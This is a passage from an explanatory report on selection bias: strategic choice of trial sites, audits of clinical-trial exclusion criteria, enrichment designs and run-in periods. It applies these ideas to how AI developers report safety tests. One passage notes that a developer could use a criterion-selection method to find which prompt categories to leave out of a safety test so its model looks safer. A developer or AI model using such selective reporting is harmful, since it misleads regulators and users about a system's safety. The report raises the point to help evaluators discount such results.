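Now suppose the researcher privately learns the effect in one of the cities before the trial, perhaps from an informal pilot. If the treatment works there, the researcher runs the trial there, and otherwise runs it in the other city. The treatment then fails at the trial site only if it fails in both cities, which has probability 1/4. A bad result also requires a person with low baseline health (probability 1/2), so it occurs with probability 1/8, and the estimate is then 0. A good result means the treatment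 works in Milan only, in Copenhagen only or in both. These cases are equally likely and have average effects of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so the estimate is 2/3.

| Result | Probability, random site | Estimate, random site | Probability, chosen site | Estimate, chosen site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (0) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Middling (1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good (2) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 2/3 |

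The estimates for a chosen site assume that the evaluator expects the researcher to choose it. This evaluator is right on average, because the lower estimates exactly offset the more frequent good results. Selection still changes how much the evaluator learns from each result.

### Who gains and who loses

The evaluator approves if the estimate reaches a threshold, which stands for the cost of approving, such as giving up the best existing drug. Approval gives the evaluator the true average effect minus the threshold, and refusal gives nothing. The outcomes for four thresholds, again with an evaluator who expects selection, are:

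| Threshold | Approval rate, random site | Approval rate, chosen site | Evaluator's average gain, random site | Evaluator's average gain, chosen site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 87.5% | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 87.5% | 0.1375 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 37.5% | 0.0375 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0% | 0.0125 | 0 |

An evaluator who needs an estimate of at least 0.7 would approve after a good result from a random site, but a good result from a chosen site supports an estimate of only 2/3, so the evaluator never approves. The researcher gets no approvals, even for treatments that work in both cities, and the evaluator loses the benefit of those treatments. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. With these probabilities, it happens at any threshold between 2/3 and 3/4. Both players would do better if the researcher could commit in advance to a random site. A promise would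 not be enough, because if the evaluator believed it, the researcher could break it to get more good results and therefore more approvals.

An evaluator who needs 0.7 and wrongly believes that the site is random approves too often. Good results occur 37.5% of the time instead of 25%, and all the extra ones come from treatments that work in only one city. Each approval is worth 2/3 − 0.7, or about −0.033, on average, so this evaluator would do better to refuse everything.

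At a threshold of 0.4, a treatment that works in one city is worth approving, and selection helps the evaluator. With a random site, half of the refusals after a bad result are mistakes, because the treatment works in the other city. With a chosen site, refusing after a bad result is always right, because the treatment failed even though the researcher was free to avoid a city where it was known to fail. An evaluator who did not expect selection would gain just as much, since both kinds of evaluator refuse only after bad results. At 0.2, expecting selection changes the decision, because an evaluator who expects it refuses after a bad result, while one who does not approves everything. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, whatever the two probabilities are, site selection can only help the evaluator at thresholds below 1/2 and can only hurt above it.

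Adding an untreated comparison person would not help the evaluator in this game, because the researcher chooses the city by the treatment's effect, and an untreated person's health carries no information about that effect. A trial can therefore be well run within its site and still mislead the evaluator about the population.

Di Tillio and colleagues also consider a researcher who runs a trial in both cities and reports only the better result. With the same probabilities, a good result then supports an estimate of 5/7, or about 0.71. The evaluator who needs 0.7 would still approve, but would on average gain only half as much as with a random site. A middling result now supports an estimate of only 3/8, because the evaluator knows that the hidden result was no better.

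### When expected selection makes data more informative

The two-site model allows only three results and is meant as an illustration. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines more generally whether the best results from a larger set are more or less informative than the same number of random results. In this comparison, the evaluator knows how many results the researcher had to choose from.

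Suppose each result is the true value plus random noise. Picking the best of several raises the reported figure on average, but an evaluator who knows the size of the set can subtract the increase. Picking the best also changes how much the reported figure varies, which subtraction cannot correct. Selected results are more informative than random ones if they vary less, and less informative if they vary more.

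Normal noise, which follows the bell curve, is a favourable case because very high values are so rare that the best of several results usually falls within a narrow range. If the noise in a safety score has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10 points, the best of ten scores is about 15.4 points too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 5.9. An evaluator who knows that there were ten scores can subtract 15.4 points and get a better estimate than one random score would give. Exponential noise produces extreme high values more often. With the same initial spread, the best of ten scores has a standard deviation of about 12.4, so selection makes the reported score less informative. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases, because picking the best score shifts the result upwards but leaves its spread unchanged.

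Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, for a single reported result, a larger set to choose from always helps the evaluator if log(−log F(x)) is concave (its graph bends downwards) and always hurts if it is convex (its graph bends upwards). Here F(x) is the probability that the noise is below x. They give a stricter condition of the same kind for several reported results.

The favourable result compares the best of ten scores with one random score. Full disclosure would still be better, because an evaluator who saw all ten scores could average them for a standard deviation of 3.2. The result also depends on how the researcher selects. If the researcher discards every score below a cutoff and reports a sample of the rest, the evaluator is worse off when the noise is normal, even if the cutoff is public. When the cutoff is high, most of the remaining scores lie just above it, whatever the true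 value is.

The more important limit for scope gaming is that the basic model has one true value, and the researcher picks among noisy readings of it. That model fits a developer that runs the same test ten times and reports the best run. Testing only in English, where the developer's system really is safer, is closer to the researcher's choice between Milan and Copenhagen. An earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) left open how selection generally affects external validity when effects differ between groups.

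### Selection that the evaluator does not expect

An evaluator who mistakes the best of ten scores for a random one will overestimate the true value by 15.4 points on average. This kind of mistake does not always lead to worse decisions. Suppose that good and bad systems are equally common, and that a good system passes a test 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If the developer secretly runs the test twice and reports the better result, the good system passes 99% of the time and the bad one 19%. Both rates have risen by nine points, so an evaluator who considers passing a bad system as harmful as failing a good one is no worse off. Di Tillio and colleagues prove this for any noise symmetric around its centre.

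They also show that a strict evaluator can gain from a secret second run when the noise is normally distributed. If approving a bad system does 14.5 times as much harm as refusing a good one, the best pass mark lets through 1% of bad systems and 59% of good ones. A secret second run raises those rates to 2% and 83%, and the benefit of approving more good systems outweighs the harm of approving more bad ones. But with ten secret runs, 9.6% of bad systems pass and the evaluator is much worse off. An evaluator who knew about the ten runs could avoid this by raising the pass mark.

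In practice, an evaluator may suspect selection without knowing how many results the researcher had to choose from. The evaluator is then worse off than if they knew the number, but in one example with normally distributed noise, an evaluator unsure whether the researcher had one result or two often still did better than with a random result.

The researcher can also lose from this uncertainty. Because the evaluator can't see how many results the researcher collected, the researcher is tempted to collect more, and the evaluator expects this and discounts the report. With Gumbel noise, the discount cancels the whole advantage, so the researcher pays for the extra results and wins no more approvals. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a rat race. A researcher who collected fewer results would face the same discount with a less impressive result.

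### A laboratory test

Degan, Li and Xie (2019) ran a simplified two-site game with paid participants in Montreal and reported the results in a paper also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*. They removed the baseline noise, so a trial revealed the exact effect at its site. Two bins represented the two sites. Each held 50 balls, which were all red or all blue with equal probability. The researcher chose which bin's colour both players would see. If the evaluator then approved, the researcher earned 100 points and the evaluator earned one point for every red ball in the two bins. If the evaluator refused, the researcher earned nothing and the evaluator kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. These sums correspond to thresholds of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7.

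Participants played 30 rounds in which the researcher knew nothing in advance, then 30 in which the researcher privately learned the colour of one bin before choosing. Cotton (2017), who discussed the experiment at a workshop, describes the researcher as choosing between reporting a first piece of evidence and drawing a second to report instead. Three sessions had a total of 18 researchers and 18 evaluators, paired anonymously and at random each round. In a fourth session, 18 other evaluators played with a computer that always followed the predicted strategy.

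The human researchers followed that strategy in 83.9% of their choices: they showed a bin they knew to be red and avoided one they knew to be blue. A third of them did so in all 30 rounds. Evaluators were further from the prediction. In two situations, an evaluator who expects selection should switch from always approving to never approving once the researcher has private information:

| Situation | Predicted change in approvals | With human researchers | With the computer |
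|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of 10, blue bin shown | 100% to 0% | 60% to 43% | 88% to 37% |
| Fixed sum of 70, red bin shown | 100% to 0% | 51% to 46% | 65% to 46% |

Both changes were statistically significant with the computer, but neither was with human researchers. Degan and colleagues suggest that some evaluators were naive about selection and that others may have been unsure whether a human researcher would exploit the private information. The two parts always ran in the same order, so practice may also have affected the results.

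The figures for the fixed sum of 70 are weak evidence that people ignore selection. Even when selection was impossible, evaluators approved only about half the time after seeing a red bin. Mistakes also cost them little, and a regulator with more at stake might take more care. With the computer, a project showing a red bin was worth 66.7 points on average, against 70 for refusing. With human researchers, who sometimes departed from the strategy, it was worth about 68.7. Approving therefore cost between 1.3 and 3.3 points, or 13 to 33 Canadian cents, and only four of the 60 rounds counted towards a participant's pay.

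To remove luck from the comparison, Degan and colleagues calculated what each player's choices would earn on average. With private information, researchers earned more when the fixed sum was 40 (64.5 points against 59.0) and when it was 70 (33.7 against 29.2). At 10 there was no clear difference. Researchers would have been worse off at both 10 and 70 if evaluators had been fully rational, but the real evaluators did not discount the results enough. Evaluators gained from selection at 10 and 40 and lost at 70, as predicted. At 70 their average fell from 69.9 points to 68.4, although refusing every time would have earned them 70. Researchers profited at the expense of the strictest evaluators, so the credibility crisis, in which both sides lose, did not occur.

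### What applies to AI developers and regulators

Like the researcher, an AI developer often knows from internal tests where its model does well, chooses which results to publish, and benefits when a regulator or customer accepts them. A reader who expects the developer to have picked favourable conditions should take a bad result very seriously, because the untested conditions are probably no better. The more the developer knew and the more tests it could choose from, the more the reader should discount a good result. If the possible harm is severe, the reader will also require strong evidence, and even a developer whose system is safe under all conditions may be unable to prove it with tests it selected itself.

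The models leave out repeated dealings. Degan and colleagues note that the game does not rely on reputation, and their anonymous pairings kept participants from building one. Large AI developers, however, deal with many of the same regulators and customers each time they release an AI model. If a developer publishes a flattering figure and its AI model then does badly in use, readers may doubt the developer's next figure. That could discourage selection, but only if someone measures the harm in use and compares it with the original test result. Neither the models nor the experiment can show how strong this effect would be.

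A declared scope can also reveal more than the name of a city does in the model. Milan and Copenhagen are interchangeable to the evaluator, so learning where the trial took place gives no hint of selection. Degan and colleagues point out that this depends on the researcher being equally likely to have inside information about either site. With an English-only safety test, a reader can see which languages are missing and may know that similar models fail more often in them. The declared scope may not show other choices, such as how many times the developer ran the test or which prompts it dropped after seeing failures. For those choices, the reader has to guess how much selection took place, as the evaluator does in the model.

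A regulator could approve a chatbot for English alone, whereas the evaluator in these games must approve or refuse the treatment for both cities together. In the laboratory game, an evaluator who could approve only the bin on show would not have had to guess about the other one.

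## Studies of exclusions from clinical trials

A clinical trial's written eligibility criteria, which determine who may enter, define much of its scope. Outside researchers can apply these criteria to hospital records and count the patients the trial would have excluded, and they have done this for hundreds of trials. Far fewer researchers have followed excluded patients to learn whether the treatment worked less well in them or did more harm.

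### Why trials exclude people

Some exclusions protect people who would be in danger if they took part. Heirali, Heybati and colleagues (2025), in *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine*, graded the exclusions in 75 trials, most of whose patients were in intensive care. They considered an exclusion strongly justified if, for example, the trial treatment would probably harm the person, or if another treatment would make the trial treatment's effect hard to interpret. In 71 of the 75 trials, researchers excluded people at unacceptable risk of a known adverse reaction.

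Exclusions also make a trial more precise. Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues (2015) explain in *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* that outcomes vary less in a uniform group, so a treatment's effect is easier to tell from chance. The number of participants a trial needs rises with the square of the outcome's standard deviation. If the standard deviation on a symptom scale is 8 points in a uniform group and 12 in a mixed group, a trial of the uniform group needs 44% as many people to detect the same effect. Patients with several illnesses are also more likely to drop out, which can spoil the comparison between treated and untreated groups.

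Peter Rothwell, a neurologist at the University of Oxford, accepts that trials need this internal validity but thinks medicine neglects external validity, which is whether a trial's result holds elsewhere. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, argues that journals, funders, ethics committees, drug companies and regulators all give it a low priority. He thinks this is partly because anyone trained in statistics can work out internal validity from first principles, while judging external validity requires knowledge of the disease and how ordinary clinics manage it. He asks that a trial's design and report let a doctor judge which patients the result applies to, and doesn't expect any trial to apply to everyone.

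Trial reports often omit eligibility criteria. Rothwell cites a review of trials that led the US National Institutes of Health to issue alerts to doctors. The trials had an average of 31 eligibility criteria, of which the main report gave 63% and the alert 19%. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) cites a comparison of 255 published cancer trials with their protocols. The published criteria differed from those in the protocol in 56% of the trials, and 96.7% of the differences made the trial population look broader than it was.

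Even a full list of criteria would leave out some of what matters. One trial of surgery to prevent strokes accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records and rejected 40% of applicants. In published series of the same operation over the next five years, deaths from surgery were eight times as common as in the trial. Rothwell also compares two trials of the blood thinner warfarin whose patients had fairly similar recorded characteristics. Bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in one as in the other, even after researchers adjusted for the recorded differences. Reweighting one trial to match the other would have predicted the bleeding rate badly, because the recorded characteristics did not include whatever caused the difference.

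### How many patients the criteria rule out

The best-known audit of exclusions is *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Controlled Trials Published in High-Impact General Medical Journals* (Van Spall, Toren and colleagues, 2007). It sampled 283 trials published between 1994 and 2006, and two reviewers independently graded every exclusion. Of the trials, 81.3% excluded people for common medical conditions, 72.1% for age and 54.1% for taking commonly prescribed medicines. The reviewers considered only 47.2% of the exclusions strongly justified. He and colleagues report that 84.1% of the trials had poorly justified exclusions.

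Heirali and colleagues adapted the same grading scheme for the intensive-care trials, published between 2018 and 2023, and found the exclusions better justified. They rated 74.2% of 1,455 exclusions as strongly justified and only 5.4% as poorly justified, although 60% of the trials had at least one poorly justified exclusion, such as a language barrier or a lack of health insurance. The trial investigators gave no reason for 67.3% of the exclusions. The two audits cover different kinds of medicine, so the difference in their results does not show that trials have improved.

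A good reason for excluding patients does not make a trial's results more applicable to them. For example, researchers may reasonably exclude patients with kidney disease because the drug might harm them, but the trial then provides no evidence about the patients for whom the drug is most worrying. Grades of justification help readers judge the researchers' conduct, but to judge the scope of the evidence, readers also need to know how many patients the criteria rule out and how those patients would fare.

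A review by He and colleagues collected 50 studies that had applied the eligibility criteria of 305 trials, covering 31 physical conditions, to records of real patients. The median trial would have excluded 77.1% of patients with the condition it was meant to treat. For asthma the median was 96%, and for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, it was 34.9%. Many of the studies had weaknesses, such as comparing a trial with patients for whom its treatment was not intended. Among the studies at low risk of bias, the median was 60.8%. But most studies could check only some of a trial's criteria, which makes the estimates too low.

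The same trial can have very different exclusion rates, depending on the patients it is compared with. One atrial fibrillation trial would have excluded 32.3% of patients in one set of records and 71.1% in another. Exclusion rates for cancer trials vary too. *Rationale, Strengths, and Limitations of Real-World Evidence in Oncology* (Azoulay, 2022) describes an analysis of more than 125,000 people in the Alberta Cancer Registry who had one of 11 common cancers. Criteria found in most cancer trials ruled out 38% of them. These included age over 75, which alone applied to a quarter of the patients, anaemia, heart, kidney or liver disease, uncontrolled diabetes and an earlier cancer.

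The audits give mixed evidence about motive. Van Spall and colleagues found that industry-sponsored trials were more likely to exclude people because of their age, other illnesses or other medicines. In a review by He and colleagues, the share of patients excluded was 15.7 percentage points higher in industry-funded trials than in publicly funded ones, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the disease and other features of the studies. The unadjusted difference may have arisen because companies run more trials in diseases where all sponsors exclude many people.

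Some trials exclude few patients. GISSI-1, a trial of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks, recruited 90% of the patients who reached hospital within 12 hours with a definite diagnosis and no medical reason to avoid the drug. Lung-MAP (2025), a US lung cancer research programme, reported that a trial with unusually broad entry criteria had quickly enrolled patients largely representative of the US population. The drug combination tested in that trial did not significantly extend survival.

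### Whether the result differs for excluded patients

An exclusion rate of 77% corresponds only to the untested share w in the earlier bound on a harm rate. As He and colleagues point out, exclusions matter only if the benefits or harms of treatment differ systematically between included and excluded patients.

Audits often fail to separate whether a trial's participants resemble ordinary patients from whether its results apply to those patients. Kennedy-Martin and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that compared drug-trial participants with ordinary patients in cardiology, mental health and cancer. They report that 37 studies (71.2%) found trial samples unrepresentative, or found differences that might affect whether the results applied elsewhere, or both. Most of these studies compared patients' characteristics or counted the ineligible, which cannot show whether a drug works differently in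 ineligible patients. Kennedy-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a result can hold for patients unlike those in the trial. One of the studies they reviewed concluded that doctors could safely give a blood thinner to heart patients whom the drug's trials would have excluded.

The most direct way to test whether a trial's results apply to excluded patients is to treat those patients and record their outcomes. Salmasi, Lii and colleagues (2022), in *A literature review of the impact of exclusion criteria on generalizability*, looked for studies of chronic pain that did this and found one, a Dutch trial for low back pain. It followed 241 randomised patients, 455 who were eligible but not randomised, and 452 who failed the criteria but received the treatment anyway. Most of the 452 were excluded because of psychological problems. Among patients with pain from the small joints of the spine,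 the excluded group improved by 0.4 points less on a ten-point pain scale. Among those with pain from the joints at the base of the spine, pain relief did not differ. For both kinds of pain, the excluded patients' odds of calling the treatment a success were about 30% lower.

The Dutch researchers thought these differences too small to matter to patients. Salmasi and colleagues agree about the pain scores but not about perceived success. They calculate that for every 8 to 12 excluded patients treated, one additional patient saw no success, and patients who see no success tend to seek more care and return to work more slowly. The comparison cannot show why the excluded patients did worse, because all of them received the treatment. It may have helped them less, or they may have been likely to recover less well anyway.

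### Relaxing the criteria in patient records

*Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (Liu, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021) applied a program called Trial Pathfinder to the medical records of 61,094 Americans with advanced lung cancer. The team, which included staff of the drug company Genentech, built the program to emulate trials. It finds patients who received either a trial's drug or the comparison treatment in ordinary care, applies the trial's eligibility criteria, and compares survival. It can then drop criteria and repeat the comparison. The main measure is the hazard ratio, the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a figure below 1 favours the drug.

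The program judges each criterion by adding it to combinations of the others and taking a weighted average of the resulting changes in the hazard ratio. This average is the criterion's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Across ten lung cancer trials, several common criteria, including blood pressure and some laboratory tests, had little effect on the hazard ratio. When Liu and colleagues kept only the criteria that mattered, the average number of eligible patients rose from 1,553 to 3,209. According to a summary in *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, the hazard ratio fell by 0.05, so the drugs looked slightly better in the larger group.

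This suggests that trials turn away many people who would benefit, but the fall in the hazard ratio is partly a product of the method. Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-driven trial design* that Trial Pathfinder keeps a criterion only if applying it makes the treatment look better. The researchers, who work for Pfizer, used a modified version on two trials of dupilumab, a drug for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They measured the yearly rate of flare-ups with the drug divided by the rate without it.

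| Patients | Rate ratio, COPD | Rate ratio, asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Original randomised trial | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Records, no trial criteria | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Records, all the trial criteria they could apply | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Records, only the criteria the program kept | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The selected criteria admitted many more patients than the full set did, with 118,739 against 4,333 for COPD and 219,580 against 115,761 for asthma. They also made the drug look better than it did in the records as a whole. The abstract reports that the estimates changed by less than 10%, but the COPD ratio fell by nearly a third, from 0.51 to 0.35. The 0.51 estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.79), so chance may explain much of the fall. Even so, a drug can look better in a large selected population than in the full records. A developer that ran the same calculation on the categories of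 prompt in a safety test would learn which ones to leave out to make its model look safer.

An attempt to repeat the method in another cancer was less successful. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), a study funded by the drug company Sanofi, covers nine trials in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and uses two databases of patient records. It found some criteria that trials could probably relax, including some laboratory thresholds, but the two databases often led to different recommendations. The emulations also often failed to reproduce the trials' results. In one database only three of the nine gave a statistically significant result, and in the other only one agreed with its trial. For one drug, the trial's hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.39, while the emulation gave 1.08 with the trial's criteria and 1.12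 without them. Because the emulation was so far from the trial's result, the small change from dropping the criteria is weak evidence that they don't matter.

Even a reliable hazard ratio would not show how much harm a drug does, because two groups can have the same relative benefit from it and very different rates of side effects. The myeloma study recommends a separate safety analysis before anyone relaxes a trial's eligibility criteria.

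### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

The heart drug spironolactone is a standard example of harm that appeared after a trial with narrow criteria. Spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart. The danger is greater for people who have poor kidney function or take ACE inhibitors, common heart drugs that also raise potassium. In RALES, a trial reported in 1999, Bertram Pitt and colleagues gave spironolactone or a placebo to 1,663 people with severe heart failure, nearly all of whom took an ACE inhibitor. They excluded people who already had high potassium or poor kidney function. Spironolactone cut the risk of death by 30%, and serious potassium problems affected 2% of those who took it, compared with 1% of those on placebo.

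In a 2004 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, David Juurlink and colleagues linked prescriptions to hospital records to study older people in Ontario who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure. Between 1994 and 2001, spironolactone prescriptions in this group rose from 34 to 149 per 1,000 patients, with a jump straight after RALES. Hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 to 11 per 1,000, and deaths linked to them rose from 0.3 to 2 per 1,000. Juurlink and colleagues estimated that Ontario had 560 more of these admissions and 73 more of these deaths in 2001 than expected from earlier trends. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, though doctors would have expected both from the trial's results.

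The extent of the harm is disputed. Juurlink and colleagues compared rates over time, so other changes in heart failure care could account for part of the rise. In 2010 Li Wei and colleagues published a similar analysis in the *BMJ*, which found that prescribing in Tayside, Scotland, also rose sharply after RALES but admissions for high potassium did not. They suggested that closer monitoring of patients' blood might explain the difference. If so, the drug was dangerous in Ontario partly because patients there did not get the frequent blood tests that RALES participants had, and the exclusions were only one way in which practice departed from the trial.

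Exclusion rates alone would not have revealed the danger. He and colleagues report that the RALES criteria would have ruled out about 75% of heart-failure patients in one set of records and 76% in another. Those figures include people whose heart failure was too mild for the trial, who were not necessarily at special risk from potassium. A doctor reading the trial in 1999 needed to notice the exclusions for kidney function and potassium, and to know that both bear directly on how the drug does harm.

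### Screening before formal enrolment

Written criteria are only part of how trials select patients. Rothwell imagines a trial of a blood-pressure drug in a hospital clinic. Fewer than 10% of patients with high blood pressure attend such clinics. Only one of the ten physicians who see them at this hospital takes part, and that physician mostly sees young patients whose condition resists treatment. If the ten physicians have equal numbers of patients, the trial can reach at most 1% of local patients before anyone applies the written criteria. Some trials narrow the group again after enrolment, using a period of treatment before randomisation.

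*Pre‐Screening in Clinical Trials* (Armitage, 2025) describes an informal step in which staff decide whom to invite to formal screening, often from health records and without speaking to the patient. They may pass over people who have missed appointments, live far away, speak another language or have young children, even if the trial's criteria don't exclude them. Armitage attributes this to incentives. Sponsors set recruitment deadlines, seldom pay for this early work, and often penalise a clinic when someone it puts forward fails formal screening. Staff can reasonably respond by inviting only the people who seem most likely to pass, without intending to make the drug look better, but this makes the trial population narrower than the criteria suggest.

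Armitage's article is a commentary and does not measure how many people are excluded before formal screening. Few trials record that number, and many do not even report how many people they assessed for eligibility, which is the next step. *Inadequate reporting of participants eligible for randomized controlled trials* examines 360 trials published in 2017, of which 242 gave the number assessed. Armitage wants CONSORT, the standard checklist for trial reports, to require the number excluded before screening as well.

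Indirect evidence suggests that unwritten selection affects trial results. Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, emulated 11 major cancer trials using records from about 280 US cancer clinics. Even when they applied the trials' criteria strictly, the treatment benefit, measured by the hazard ratio, was 35% weaker on average than in the trials. They suggest that doctors recruit patients with better prospects even when the criteria don't require it.

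Orcutt and colleagues then used a looser set of criteria and divided the patients into three groups by their predicted risk of death. In a colorectal cancer trial, the better treatment had added 7.5 months to median survival. In the emulation, it added 7.3 months for low-risk patients, 3.9 for medium-risk patients and 0.1 for high-risk patients. In one prostate cancer trial, however, the high-risk group gained 11.7 months and the low-risk group gained nothing. Doctors chose these patients' treatments for reasons that the records may not capture, so some of the weaker benefit may come from the emulation rather than from who entered the trials.

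### How far the comparison with AI tests goes

He and colleagues observe that trials usually select patients with more to gain from treatment and less risk of side effects. Age, other illnesses and other medicines are the most common grounds for exclusion, and all three make side effects more likely. An AI developer that tests its system only in short English conversations with its own safeguards switched on may likewise leave out the conditions in which the system fails most.

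The main medical reason for exclusions, however, does not apply to most AI safety tests. Researchers keep patients with failing kidneys out of a trial because the drug might kill them. A dangerous answer to a test prompt hurts nobody if it stays in the laboratory, so a safety test should seek out the cases most likely to produce one. Tests with human volunteers, or with AI agents that can act on real computer systems, are exceptions because they can do real damage.

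Precision is also a weaker excuse for omitting prompts from an AI evaluation than for excluding patients from a trial. Finding 300 more patients can take years and a great deal of money, while a developer can run 300 more prompts in an afternoon. The developer still needs people to write or collect realistic prompts and judge the answers, which is harder in Yoruba than in French, but this costs little compared with a trial. A developer can also run the omitted prompts later on the same version of the model, whereas researchers cannot add excluded patients to a finished trial.

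Patients are better protected than chatbot users in one respect. A doctor prescribing spironolactone can measure the patient's potassium first, compare it with the trial's limit, and repeat the test a week later. Nobody compares each chatbot user with the conditions of the safety test unless the developer builds that check into the product.

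## Enrichment designs and run-in periods

Some researchers narrow a trial to people in whom a drug's effect, if it has one, will be easy to detect. They call this enrichment, and regulators allow it on certain terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, explains its terms in *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), guidance that is not legally binding.

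### Three kinds of enrichment

One kind of enrichment reduces noise, or variation unrelated to the drug. For example, researchers may admit only patients whose blood pressure is steady from visit to visit, or leave out people likely to skip doses. The FDA warns that this can produce too little information about elderly people and those with several illnesses. It also doubts that unrelated illnesses and medicines always interfere with measuring a drug's effect.

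Prognostic enrichment selects patients at high risk of the event the drug is meant to prevent. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death. If 10% of patients would otherwise die, it saves five in every hundred, and a trial needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 1% would otherwise die, it saves one in two hundred, and the trial needs about 4,700 per group. The first survival trial of the heart drug enalapril enrolled 253 very ill patients, and 44% of those on placebo died within six months. Later trials in healthier patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people. Enalapril cut deaths by a larger proportion in the sickest patients, although researchers usually expect the proportional benefit to be the same at every level of risk. Applying the first trial's percentage to milder cases would therefore have overestimated the benefit.

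Enrolling high-risk people in a safety study gives researchers more harmful events to count. The FDA recommends this for testing whether new diabetes drugs cause heart attacks and strokes, because a trial of low-risk people would have to be very large to rule that out.

Predictive enrichment selects patients who are likely to respond to the drug. For example, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab attaches to HER2, a protein that about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. In trials limited to patients whose cancer had spread and overproduced HER2, the drug lengthened median survival by about five months. The FDA estimates that a trial of all patients with advanced breast cancer would have shown a gain of less than two months. Because trastuzumab can damage the heart, such a small gain might not have justified approval.

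### Why selecting responders makes a trial smaller

Suppose a drug lowers a symptom score by 10 points in half of patients and does nothing for the rest, so the average effect is 5 points. The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the effect makes the trial about four times as large. If the score has a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 63 people in each group when they enrol only patients who respond to the drug and about 251 when they enrol everyone.

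More generally, let s be the share of patients who get the full effect, and let f be the effect in the others as a fraction of the full effect. A trial of everyone needs this many times as many people as a trial of responders alone:

1 / (s + (1 − s)f)²

The formula reproduces the ratios in the FDA's guidance:

| Share who get the full effect | Ratio if the others get no effect | Ratio if the others get half the effect |
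|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 16 | 2.6 |

These ratios assume a perfect test for identifying responders and leave out the screening needed to find them. To enrol 126 responders when half of patients respond, researchers must screen about 252 people, which is half the size of the unselected trial.

The enriched trial finds an effect of 10 points. This is correct for responders but twice the average for all patients with the disease. Reweighting by the share of responders gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, but the zero is an assumption, because the trial included no non-responders.

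Patients who don't respond to a drug may still have side effects. Suppose 10% of patients respond to a drug, and that it prevents five deaths per hundred responders but causes one death per hundred people who take it. Among responders, it saves a net four lives per hundred. If doctors give it to everyone, it prevents 0.5 deaths per hundred patients and causes one.

For this reason, the FDA wants a trial's sponsor to consider whether doctors will be able to select patients in the same way as in the trial. A doctor can order a HER2 test before prescribing trastuzumab. But if researchers enroll only people who have already done well on a drug, doctors cannot identify such people among new patients, and a new patient's likely benefit could be much smaller than the trial's average.

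The sponsor should also describe how it selected patients in the trial's protocol, its final report and the drug's label. If only half of the people screened passed the entry test, the sponsor should report this and assess what it means for the response rate in the whole population. In most trials that select likely responders, the FDA encourages sponsors to include some patients who lack the marker, unless there is good evidence that the drug will not work in them. This group is usually too small to establish whether the drug works in such patients, but it provides a rough estimate of the effect. The agency can still approve a drug tested only in an enriched group.

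### How a run-in lowers the side-effect rate

In a trial with a run-in period, researchers select participants again after they have joined. They give every eligible patient the same treatment, either a placebo or the drug, usually for a few weeks. They then drop people who skipped doses, reacted badly or, in some placebo run-ins, got better. They randomise the rest to the drug or a comparison treatment and count the results from that point.

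Suppose 1,000 people take the drug during the run-in and 100 leave because of side effects. The researchers randomise the other 900, and 5% of those assigned to the drug have side effects later. The rate after randomisation is 5%, but the rate for a patient starting the drug is nearly three times as high:

10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5%

This happened in trials of carvedilol, a heart failure drug that can make the condition worse at first. *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality* (1996) reports that in a US programme that randomised 1,094 patients, 7.8% of those on placebo died, compared with 3.2% of those on carvedilol. Worsening heart failure, counted as an adverse reaction, was also less common with carvedilol. But these patients had already completed a run-in on the drug. In the part of the programme for severe heart failure, patients took a low dose for two weeks, and ten (8%) left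 because of adverse events. After randomisation, 11.4% of patients in each group dropped out, so carvedilol seemed as easy to tolerate as placebo. Counting the run-in, a patient starting the drug had about an 18% chance of stopping at some stage.

The FDA notes that some patients who left the run-ins of two large carvedilol studies died. It accepts that the drug benefited the randomised patients, but says the run-ins made it seem better tolerated than it would be in people starting treatment. The deaths are unlikely to cancel the survival benefit, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. To offset it, carvedilol would have had to kill about one in 22 people during the run-in, but even in the severely ill group only 8% left because of adverse events of any kind.

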